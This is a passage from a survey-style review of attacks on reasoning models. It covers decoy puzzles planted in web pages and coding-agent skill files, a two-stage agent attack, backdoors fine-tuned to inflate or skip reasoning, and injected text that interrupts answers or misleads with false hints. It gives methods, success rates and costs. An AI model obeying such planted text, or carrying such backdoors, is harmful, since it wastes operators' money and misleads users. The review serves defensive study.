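This slightly simplifies the objective that Kumar and colleagues give. It uses an expectation because the same input can produce traces of different lengths. The first condition requires the answer $y$ to stay similar and not mention the planted material. The second requires $G$, the verdict of a guardrail (a program that screens inputs for attacks), to be the same for the altered content as for the original.

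The content usually contains a decoy task, an irrelevant but laborious problem. To choose one, Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens three models spent on six kinds of problem:

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (abstract pattern puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
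| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A problem's difficulty for humans poorly predicts how many tokens the models use on it. They used more than twice as many tokens on a simple Sudoku as on problems that most of the world's best school mathematicians can't solve. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check. Each failed check sends the model back to an earlier step. If it can't tell whether a step is right, it has little to guide a longer search.

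They didn't test this explanation separately, and the gap between Sudoku and the olympiad varies from more than threefold on o1 to about 1.4-fold on DeepSeek-R1. But one of their failed attempts fits the explanation. When a decoy was too complicated, the model wrote that the solution was too long, assumed a result and moved on, which shortened the trace.

In most of the tests, the puzzle was a Markov decision process, a set of states with rewards and rules for moving between them. The solver has to calculate how much each state is worth in the long run. The attacker has a language model write variations on the best puzzles so far and keeps those that use the most tokens. The search runs each puzzle several times and averages the logarithms of the token counts, so that a single unusually long trace doesn't skew the result.

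A puzzle alone isn't enough, since the model may ignore it or print the solution next to the real answer. The planted text also gives the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle and leave the solution out of the answer. In some failed versions, the model wrote in its trace that the request was suspicious, then skipped the puzzle.

Attackers can insert the decoy in two ways. A *context-agnostic* decoy is a general template that fits any page, so an attacker can spread it over many pages with little effort. A *context-aware* decoy takes more work because it refers to the subject of the page and makes the puzzle look necessary for understanding it, but it is harder to filter out.

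### What a decoy costs on factual questions and stories

The largest test used a context-agnostic decoy on nine models. FreshQA consists of factual questions, here accompanied by long Wikipedia extracts, and SQuAD of questions about short Wikipedia passages. MuSR contains stories of several hundred words from which the model has to work out a murderer, the location of an object or the best way to assign people to tasks. The test included 100 questions from each of the first two sets and 150 from MuSR. These are the averages for OpenAI's o1:

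| Question set | Without decoy | With decoy | Increase | Accuracy without / with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% / 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% / 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% / 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% / 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% / 64% |

The increases range from 6 to 46 times, but the puzzle adds a similar number of tokens wherever it appears, about 6,400 to 7,300. SQuAD has the largest ratio because o1 normally uses only 160 tokens on its questions, so the 46-fold increase doesn't mean that such questions are especially vulnerable.

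Operators should therefore estimate the damage from the added tokens. At the \$50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, 7,000 extra tokens cost 35 cents. The attacker has to write the decoy only once, and it is only about 340 tokens long. If 10,000 questions led applications to read the page, their operators would pay about \$3,500 in total.

No one knows how often this would happen. Kumar and colleagues put the decoy directly into the models' input. A real attacker would also have to get the page into search results and keep a wiki's editors from removing the puzzle.

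Reasoning usually grew less in other models than in o1. On SQuAD, it grew 20-fold in GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. On FreshQA, it grew 6-fold in GPT-5 and 5-fold in Claude 3.7. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew no more than about 2-fold on the MuSR stories. The paper's summaries give the largest MuSR increase as either 11-fold or 12-fold. Its results table supports 12-fold, for o4-mini on object placement; the 11-fold increase is Grok's result on murder mysteries.

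The decoy reduced accuracy only modestly. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy fell from 80% to 79% on FreshQA and from 69% to 63% on the murder mysteries, where eight of the nine models did worse. With only 50 stories per task, a change on a single model might be chance, but eight drops out of nine suggest that the decoy does some harm when the model needs to keep track of a long text. The answers almost never mentioned the puzzle. The lowest score for keeping strictly to the user's question was DeepSeek-R1's 93% on the murder mysteries, where 100% means that every answer did so.

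In a smaller FreshQA test on GPT-5, optimising the decoy or making it context-aware increased reasoning further. The ordinary context-agnostic decoy led to 3,600 reasoning tokens and an optimised version to 11,900, while a context-aware decoy led to 13,600, or 15,500 after optimisation. Kumar and colleagues report the last figure as a 27.7-fold increase, which assumes a baseline of 560 tokens, but the same table lists 640, which would make it about 24-fold. They also write that context-agnostic decoys have the stronger effect, although in these results the context-aware ones did. The best context-aware decoys were less stealthy, as the score for keeping to the question fell to 80% on DeepSeek-R1.

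An attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the page. Decoys that Kumar and colleagues optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, and decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 increased o1's reasoning 11.4-fold. Decoys optimised on the smaller o1-mini were much less effective on o1, increasing its reasoning 2.9-fold. A low effort setting limits the added reasoning but doesn't prevent it. o1's reasoning rose from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort.

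### Images and coding agents

A picture can also contain distractions. Kumar and colleagues asked models simple questions, such as what one should know about apples, and supplied either a plain picture of an apple or one with added labels, unrelated objects or an unusual artistic style. Between the 15 plain pictures and the 15 altered ones, average reasoning rose from 900 to 2,000 tokens on GPT-5, from 1,200 to 1,800 on Claude Sonnet 5, and from 1,400 to 3,800 on Kimi K2.6. This is weaker evidence of an attack than the text experiments, because a picture with more in it gives a model more to interpret, and some of the extra reasoning may be reasonable.

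The tests on coding agents are closer to real use. These programs read a project's files, write code and run it. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in the README file that describes a project, in the code, and in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. They used 30 tasks for each hiding place, such as writing a blackjack game, and checked each result with three automatic tests. All the results passed. The table compares the normal averages with those for a poisoned skill file, which had the largest effect on reasoning in every agent.

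| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal | With decoy | Increase | Other output, normal | With decoy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 4.3× | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2.8× | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× | 182 | 389 |

The largest increase in the results is 12.7-fold. The paper also gives a 17-fold increase for coding agents, but none of the tabulated averages supports it. One OpenCode run, given only as an example, used 45 times as many reasoning tokens (9,693, up from 215).

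Counting only reasoning tokens is misleading here. Claude Code's output grew more than fourfold, but its reasoning grew so little that Kumar and colleagues conclude it is more robust than the other agents. An agent that can run code may write a small program to solve the puzzle instead of reasoning through it, and the wasted tokens then appear as output at the same price. Even the decoys in README files and code, which barely changed Claude Code's reasoning, more than doubled its output.

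### Whether capable models ignore decoys

Kumar and colleagues' results conflict with an objection to OverThink in *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026). The paper argues that highly capable models recognise OverThink's decoy as irrelevant and skip it, while weaker models become so distracted that they get the user's task wrong, which reveals the attack.

They added a context-agnostic OverThink decoy to programming and mathematics problems and counted all output tokens. The programming problems came from HumanEval, a set of short tasks, and BigCodeBench, a harder set. On OpenAI's o3, the decoy lengthened the output by 24% on both programming sets and by 8% on the 2024 AIME problems, but shortened it by 7% on the 2025 AIME problems. The smaller o3-mini was far more vulnerable. Its output on HumanEval grew from 839 tokens to 9,200, though its accuracy barely changed. Two open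 models showed the second kind of failure. On BigCodeBench, the decoy nearly tripled the output of QwQ-32B and reduced its accuracy from 63.3% to 15.3%. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 64.7% to 22.0%.

Zhu and colleagues compared OverThink with their own attack, which disguises characters in the question so that the model has to decode them. That attack lengthened o3's output on HumanEval 2.8-fold without reducing accuracy. Their interest in the outcome doesn't invalidate the numbers, and the contrast between o3 and o3-mini suggests that capability helps.

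Another explanation is that a programming exercise already contains everything the model needs, so a retrieved text about a puzzle is irrelevant. In one example, o3 noted that the user had probably attached the text by mistake. OverThink targets questions that the model can't answer without reading the planted source, so the model has a reason to take the source seriously, including its claim that the puzzle matters.

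Decoys increased GPT-5's reasoning 6-fold on FreshQA and 20-fold on SQuAD, even though OpenAI released that model after o3. The coding agents are an even closer comparison because they combine a recent model with programming tasks. GPT-5.4 produced almost four times as much output when the decoy was in a file that the agent had to consult. Decoys therefore do work on capable models, at least when they are in material that the task requires. The objection holds for decoys that are plainly out of place. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would give o3 the FreshQA questions or GPT-5 the HumanEval tasks with Zhu and colleagues' decoy.

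Kumar and colleagues claim that newer models are becoming more vulnerable. Under the same attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. These figures show that decoys still work on recent models, but they are weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

The comparison of OpenAI's models starts with o3-mini, a small model, but the older and larger o1 used 7,150 tokens on FreshQA, twice as many as GPT-5. The order of o3-mini and GPT-5 is also reversed on SQuAD, where o3-mini used 4,900 tokens and GPT-5 used 2,940. Kumar and colleagues give no figure for Fable 5 without the attack, so its longer traces might partly reflect a general tendency to reason more.

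OverThink and ReasoningBomb show how much rankings of attacks depend on the criteria used. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on o1 with FreshQA questions. OverThink raised the number of reasoning tokens from 920 to 13,500, while ReasoningBomb raised it only to 1,100, and its puzzle material often ended up in the answers. But ReasoningBomb's puzzles are complete requests and were not designed to leave the answer to another question unchanged.

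ReasoningBomb emphasises the ratio of output to input tokens, and OverThink scores poorly on that measure. In the large FreshQA test on o1, the model received 7,600 tokens and generated about 7,200, a ratio just below 1, while ReasoningBomb reached 287. Most of OverThink's input comes from long Wikipedia extracts, which the attacker doesn't pay for. Each paper uses a measure that suits its own attack, and neither ranking shows an operator which attack is more dangerous.

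### Agents that fetch the extra work themselves

An agent decides which pages to open and reasons again after each step. OTora, an attack by Li, Mu and colleagues, exploits both behaviors in two stages. First, a short piece of text leads the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. This text might be in an email, a product description or the instructions that one part of an application passes to another. The page then gives the agent a laborious problem to solve. The attack uses two stages because the places that carry the short text are often too limited and unreliable for a long puzzle, whereas attackers can put anything they like on their own page.

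The page also contains general instructions about how to reason from then on. The agents in these tests alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, and they reread the full history before each new thought. Instructions that enter this history once can therefore lengthen every later step, even after the agent has finished the puzzle.

To find effective pages, the attacker runs the whole agent on many candidates and gives each candidate $r$ a score,

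$$\text{Score}(r) = S_{\text{tokens}}(r) + S_{\text{correct}}(r) - \text{Var}\,[S_{\text{tokens}}(r)].$$

The first term is the average increase in reasoning tokens per step, starting when the agent opens the page. The second rewards a correct final result. The third subtracts the variance of the increase over repeated runs, which penalises pages that work only sometimes. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, dropping the second and third terms reduced the share of runs in which the page took effect from 92% to 52%.

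The first stage is difficult without access to the model's weights. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the planted text led the agent to open the page in 39% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task and where the text was injected. With white-box access to Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it did so in 89% to 95% of attempts. The table shows the second stage for the shopping agent, which searches an online shop for a product and buys it.

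| Model | Time, normal | Time under attack | Reasoning tokens | Page took effect | Accuracy, normal / attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1× | 82% | 92% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7× | 92% | 95% / 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1× | 90% | 96.0% / 96.3% |

Agents that handled email or operated a computer slowed down by similar factors. Li, Mu and colleagues estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the success rates of its two stages. For the shopping agent, the estimate at the most favourable injection point is about 87% on Llama and 48% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

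The lasting instructions contribute less than the puzzle. Without them, an OverThink-style puzzle that fit the agent's task well raised Llama's reasoning tokens 7.6-fold and took effect in 93% of runs. Adding the instructions brought the increase to 9.7-fold. A puzzle unrelated to the task raised reasoning tokens 10.2-fold but took effect in only 60% of runs.

Li, Mu and colleagues describe their attack as inflating tool use as well as reasoning. The agent does make at least one needless call, to fetch the attacker's page, and each further call would add another request. But the main results report only time and reasoning tokens, not tool calls, so they can't show how much of the delay comes from additional actions. The reasoning-token counts cover only the agent's visible thoughts and actions. Of the models in the table, only GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model in the usual sense, and GPT-3.5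 Turbo long predates such models. The results show that the mechanism works in an agent's loop, but give little indication of how strong it would be against a current commercial agent, particularly if the attacker lacks the model's weights.

In their survey of resource threats, Zhang and colleagues describe two further attacks on agents. LeechHijack adds the attacker's own tasks to an agent's reasoning while the agent's results still look normal, so the attacker uses the victim's computation rather than just wasting it. CORBA targets multi-agent systems with a prompt that copies itself from one agent to the next and keeps them all busy.

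### Triggers trained into the model

Gu and colleagues distinguish the part of a computation that requires more work under attack from the route by which an attacker reaches it. Decoys increase the number of tokens the model generates, and they reach the model through a document. An attacker can get the same result through training data. In a *backdoor* attack, someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. The attacker might contribute to a public dataset that others use for fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model), or might work for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service.

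Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, noticed that asking a model to repeat a word forever doesn't work well, because the model tends not to write more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. They removed this limit by adding a single poisoned example through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than a dollar. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then produced repetitive output up to the maximum of 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before.

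This attack is better at making a model unusable than at secretly raising its running costs, since any user would notice thousands of repeated words. Later backdoors lengthen the reasoning trace instead and preserve the answer. *BadReasoner* (Yi and Fei, 2025) also lets the attacker choose how much reasoning to add. Each training example pairs a trigger, repeated a certain number of times, with a correct reasoning trace to which another model has added a matching number of unnecessary checks and refinements. After fine-tuning, the model reasons for longer when the trigger is repeated more times. Yi and Fei report reasoning traces several times longer with no loss of accuracy. This control could help an attacker keep the added reasoning below a limit that would raise an alarm.

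Liu, Li and colleagues, in *BadThink*, presented at AAAI in 2026, call their method the first backdoor designed to cause overthinking, although BadReasoner appeared in July 2025. Their objective closely resembles that of OverThink. If $r(x)$ is the reasoning trace for a question $x$, and $x \oplus t$ is the question with the trigger attached, the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer stays the same}\} \cdot \frac{|r(x \oplus t)|}{|r(x)|}\right],$$

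while the model has to answer questions without the trigger as accurately as before. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise, so a long trace earns nothing if the answer changes.

Each poisoned example contains a question with the trigger, a very long introduction followed by the original reasoning, and the right answer. A language model writes the introduction and refines it over several rounds so that it reads fluently and suits mathematical problems without helping to solve them. The trigger is an ordinary-sounding request in unusual words, so honest users are unlikely to type it by accident.

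Liu, Li and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning examples. The trigger at least doubled the length of the trace in every run, but more poison didn't reliably lengthen it further. On a 7-billion-parameter model, traces for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, grew 17.3-fold at 10% and 17.1-fold at 40%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, they grew 10.1-fold at 10%, 12.1-fold at 30% and 10.4-fold at 40%. Liu, Li and colleagues call 10% minimal, but controlling a tenth of a dataset is demanding compared with the single example that Gao, Pang and colleagues used. They tested no rate below 10%, so the lowest effective rate is unknown.

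Across six open models and two lengths of introduction, traces grew 7- to 18-fold on MATH-500 and 30- to 64-fold on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the looser form of the GSM8K problems, which they think invites more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation, which also accounts for OverThink's result on SQuAD, is that the model adds an introduction of roughly fixed length, so the ratio is larger where the normal trace is short. Doubling the required length of the introduction raised the GSM8K ratios by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, which fits this explanation.

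The claim that the attack preserves answers is true only of some models. With the longer introduction, the 14-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on either set, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost none on GSM8K and 7.7% on MATH-500. But on GSM8K the trigger reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 82% and that of Light-R1, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, by 86%. Liu, Li and colleagues write that such deviations never amount to a critical failure, but they do under the researchers' own objective, by which an attack that changes the answer does not count as a success.

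They also compared BadThink with OverThink on 50 mathematics problems, using the 14-billion-parameter model. BadThink more than doubled the normal length of the trace in 94% of runs, while OverThink did so in 20%. Like the programming tasks of Zhu and colleagues, these problems required no outside source, so the test put OverThink at a disadvantage.

A backdoor also requires more of the attacker than this comparison suggests. The victim has to train on the poisoned data and deploy the resulting model, and then someone has to supply the trigger. The attacker can type it into the application like any other user. To make the model overthink another user's request, the attacker would have to place the trigger in a page or file that the model reads, just as with a decoy. A trigger of a few words would be much easier to hide there than a 340-token puzzle.

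## Cutting reasoning short or diverting it

An attacker can also make a model reason too little, stop before it answers, or spend its effort on the wrong thing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" to mean reasoning that is abnormally short or missing on a task that requires it.

Such attacks can cause three kinds of harm. In the kettle example, the shop's assistant might give a *wrong answer* and recommend a kettle that hard water will ruin. It might give *no answer*, leaving the customer with an empty reply or a page of unfinished reasoning. Or the attack might *weaken a safety check*, so that the model follows an instruction on a web page without identifying it as a stranger's. An attack can cause one of these harms without the others, and most experiments measure only one.

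### The argument that more reasoning makes models robust

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study from OpenAI, argue that a model resists attacks better if it reasons for longer. The usual remedy is to train a model against known attacks, which leaves it exposed to new ones. Longer reasoning needs no knowledge of the attack. It does need four things, according to the paper:

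1. The model can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data, and can tell which instructions take priority.
2. Somebody has written rules that define what the model may do and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows these rules, from its training or from the prompt.
4. The model can apply the rules to a particular case, even one unlike anything in its training data.

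Zaremba and colleagues claim only that reasoning improves the model's ability to apply its rules. They compare the model to a judge, who decides more reliably with time to think but can't repair a badly drafted law.

They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. In the main experiments, the model had to solve arithmetic or mathematics problems and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker wrote that block to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. In the *many-shot* version, the block contained many examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. For any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate approached zero as reasoning increased. It sometimes rose at first, perhaps because a model that hardly reasons can't carry out the attacker's multiplication either. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped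 working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

These tasks meet the other three conditions by design, since the prompt specifies exactly what to ignore. Requests for harmful information are less clear-cut, and an automated attacker succeeded on them within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to their grader, which still counted replies as violations when the attacker had turned the request into a harmless one, as it often did. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning protects a model when its rules are vague.

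The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each reasoning level, and the researchers then tried them at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

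The extra reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work, though the three middle levels hardly differed. A person could still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

The benefit also seems to depend on the model. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation improves robustness more when the model is already robust and when the components of the attack resemble its training data. Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi, in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason across a range of prompt attacks, and found the reasoning models only slightly more robust on average (42.51% against 45.53%, where lower is better).

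### "Think less" and "nerd sniping"

A model that can apply its rules still has to use its reasoning to do so. Zaremba and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can prevent this.

In a "think less" attack, the attacker tries to shorten the model's reasoning so that it makes more mistakes. Researchers took a prompt that human testers had discovered and added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples. The prompt sharply cut o1-mini's reasoning and made the attack succeed much more often than it did without the prompt. o1-preview resisted far better, but another prompt might have worked on that model too. An operator who selects a high effort setting therefore can't be sure that the model will reason at length on every request.

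Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. However, easy questions also produce short traces, so the monitor has to estimate how much reasoning each question needs. It would also miss most of the other attacks in the study, which left the amount of reasoning about the same or increased it.

They call the opposite failure, overthinking in unproductive loops, "nerd sniping." More reasoning helped on average, but at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount. The long reasoning may not have caused these failures, because a confusing attack could both lengthen the trace and mislead the model.

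An attacker could exploit this by giving the model a distracting task that uses up its reasoning before it considers its rules. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker sometimes found this strategy on its own. The decoys in OverThink divert reasoning similarly, but their designers try to keep the answer correct, whereas this attacker wants a wrong one.

### When the attacker can read the trace

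Zaremba and colleagues judged the models by their final answers. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) object in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that this assumes attackers can't see the reasoning trace. They tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, using budget forcing to enforce the limits and prompting a model to continue if it stopped early.

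The tests covered injected instructions that the model should ignore, attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, and harmful requests that it should refuse. Wu and colleagues first judged only the answer, then only the trace. The table gives examples from their results, showing the share of cases the model handled safely at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Test | Judged by the answer | Judged by the trace |
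|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | QwQ-32B: from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: from about 90% to below 20% |
| Extraction of a secret | QwQ-32B: from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Several models: down by 20% to 40% |

Both columns can be true of the same model. It may write the secret in its trace, conclude that it mustn't reveal it, and leave it out of the answer. More reasoning then protects the answer while giving the model more chances to write the secret in the trace. If every token carries at least some small risk $p$ of revealing forbidden material, whatever came before it, the probability that a trace of $L$ tokens reveals some is at least

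$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the cumulative risk is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. It is doubtful that every token carries the same minimum risk, since a model that has dismissed an injected instruction might never return to it. But the cumulative risk can't fall as the trace gets longer, because the model can't erase what it has already written.

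Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who injects an instruction usually wants to change the answer or trigger an action, so an instruction that appears only in the trace does little harm. The steepest fall in the table is therefore the least worrying. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions only has to read the trace. That applies to open models and to services that return the full trace, but much less to providers that return a summary or nothing.

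Hiding the trace doesn't help if the model can call tools while it reasons, because a harmful call takes effect before the model answers. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the rate at which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary because the models had no real tools and only wrote the calls as text, but it concerns the situation that matters most for agents.

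The reply therefore narrows OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it. It also supports the claim that the model needs to know its rules. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement against injected instructions mainly to their prompts, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. An operator who gives no such warning might see less improvement.

Features of a trace other than its length also affect safety. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning helped a small DeepSeek model maintain a refusal when they tampered with its internal state. But *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long reasoning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

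### Irrelevant sentences and false hints

An attacker may be able to divert a model's reasoning by adding an irrelevant sentence, without changing how much the model reasons. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that cause mistakes when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, searches for these sentences using DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, and then tests them on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

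The researchers started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 had solved. Another language model repeatedly added misleading text to each problem, and for 574 of them it found a version that DeepSeek-V3 answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 also answered 114 of these versions incorrectly. When people checked the successes, only 60% had kept the meaning of the original problem, and the model was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine.

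From these, Rajeev and colleagues chose three additions that can be attached to any problem: a piece of advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a possible answer. The question is less obviously irrelevant than the other two, since a solver might reasonably take its suggested answer as a hint. They tested all three on 225 problems with DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs.

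| Model | Normal error rate | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 1.7× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 3.0× (4.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8% | 1.94× | 1.24× | 1.24× | 2.83× (8.0%) |

The paper's summary says the likelihood of a wrong answer rose by more than 300%, which would make errors more than four times as likely, but the results show they were about three times as likely. The summary also says the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error. If the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples, the cat fact had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter.

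Tripling also means different things for rates and for odds. The odds of an error are the probability $p$ of an error divided by the probability $1-p$ of a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's odds rose from 0.0152 to 0.0471, or 3.1-fold. If an attack exactly triples the odds, the new error rate is

$$p' = \frac{3p}{1 + 2p}.$$

A model that normally gets 1.5% of its answers wrong would then get 4.4% wrong, or 29 more errors per 1,000 questions. A model with a normal error rate of 40% would reach 66.7%, or 267 more errors per 1,000. Its error rate couldn't triple, since that would make 120%. The same odds ratio adds far more errors on hard questions, but CatAttack doesn't show that such a ratio would hold for them. The three sentences caused no errors on problems from one set of American competitions.

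Chance may explain much of the threefold increase. The last column counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three opportunities to slip. Suppose the normal error rate of 1.5% refers to a single attempt and the errors are independent. Three attempts at the unchanged problem would then include at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%,$$

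almost exactly the 4.5% in the table. The same calculation gives about 8% for the smaller model, which also matches. In practice, errors cluster on the harder problems, so chance alone would probably produce fewer failures than this. The results for single sentences are a fairer guide, and they range from no effect to a doubling. Even these rest on few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

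With a sentence added, 9.9% of o1's responses and 32.5% of the smaller DeepSeek model's grew to more than twice their original length. Part of this is normal variation, because length also varies between repeated runs of the same problem.

Other changes to the input expose similar weaknesses. *MSCR* (2025) reports that replacing a single word in a mathematics problem significantly reduced accuracy in nearly all of the twelve models tested and made their responses longer. In *Seirênes* (2026), a model trained to mislead another one writes a hint that starts with a correct or familiar step and then adds a false one, such as an invalid cancellation. Such a hint is harder to dismiss than a remark about cats because it looks like part of the solution. The hints also worked on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not involved in the training.

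Turning reasoning on doesn't necessarily make a model more sceptical of what it reads. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much sources influence Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku and a Qwen model. Sources with specious numbers had nearly the same influence as sources with a plausible method, whether reasoning was on or off. A web page with invented statistics might therefore mislead the kettle assistant even if it reasons about the page at length.

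### Reasoning that never becomes an answer

A model can also reason normally and still give the user no answer. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) defines a reasoning interruption attack as one in which added text interferes with the reasoning so that the application delivers no final result. The study counts an empty answer as a successful attack and ignores whether other answers are correct.

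The attack exploits a fault in DeepSeek-R1, in which certain inputs led to a complete trace followed by an empty answer. Researchers first thought that the model was producing its end-of-reasoning marker too early, so that the answer ended up among the reasoning tokens. Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation and rejected it on three grounds:

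- When they made the model produce the marker early, the trace broke off and the reasoning continued in the answer field. An early marker therefore leads to a full answer field, not an empty one.
- A strict limit on the length of the answer barely changed the number of reasoning tokens, so the text in the trace wasn't a misplaced answer.
- When they asked the model to continue from the trace of a failed request, it produced nothing. Once they added the missing marker, it wrote a coherent answer.

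The answer was missing because the model never produced the marker. Serving software might fix this by detecting when a trace ends without a marker and inserting one.

Cui and Zuo then built an attack that exploits the opposite fault. Their injected text makes the model produce the end-of-reasoning marker early and gives it a problem that requires long reasoning. The model keeps reasoning in the answer field until it reaches the length limit, so the user gets unfinished reasoning instead of a reply. They call this "reasoning token overflow". It can also expose unsafe material that the model would otherwise have left in the reasoning trace.

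The attack needs 109 tokens of injected text, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier method, which worked about 65% of the time. An application can easily detect an empty reply, but a reply full of plausible reasoning is harder to recognise as a failure. One of Cui and Zuo's three criteria for success is that the response lacks the correct answer, so it also counts ordinary mistakes. Their stricter criterion, that the overflow fills the answer field, is better evidence of interruption.

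All of these experiments used DeepSeek-R1. The marker that worked on DeepSeek's own service failed on two other Chinese platforms running the same model, which recognised a different marker. An attacker therefore has to know which deployment will process the text, whereas a decoy task often works across models.

### Skipping the reasoning altogether

In *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 workshop paper, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe an "unthinking vulnerability" in which a model tends to behave as if it had finished reasoning when an empty reasoning block is placed before its answer. They inserted such a block by changing the template that turns a conversation into model input. Seven open models then skipped their reasoning on 90% to 100% of the 2024 AIME problems. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80% relative to normal.

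An ordinary user can't change the template, so the researchers looked for other methods, including a backdoor whose trigger makes the model skip its reasoning. The table shows how much the trigger lowered accuracy, relative to each model's normal accuracy.

| Model | Loss on MATH-500 | Loss on AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 28% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 34% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 27% | 75% |
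| QwQ | 30% | 82% |
| Marco-o1-7B | 77% | 71% |

The damage was far greater on the harder AIME problems, except on Marco-o1. An operator who checks a model only with easy questions could therefore underestimate it. The poisoning took little data, but poisoned examples made up a large share of that data. An earlier version of the study, *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used 200 poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. The trigger then reduced the average output of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 1,487 tokens to 18.

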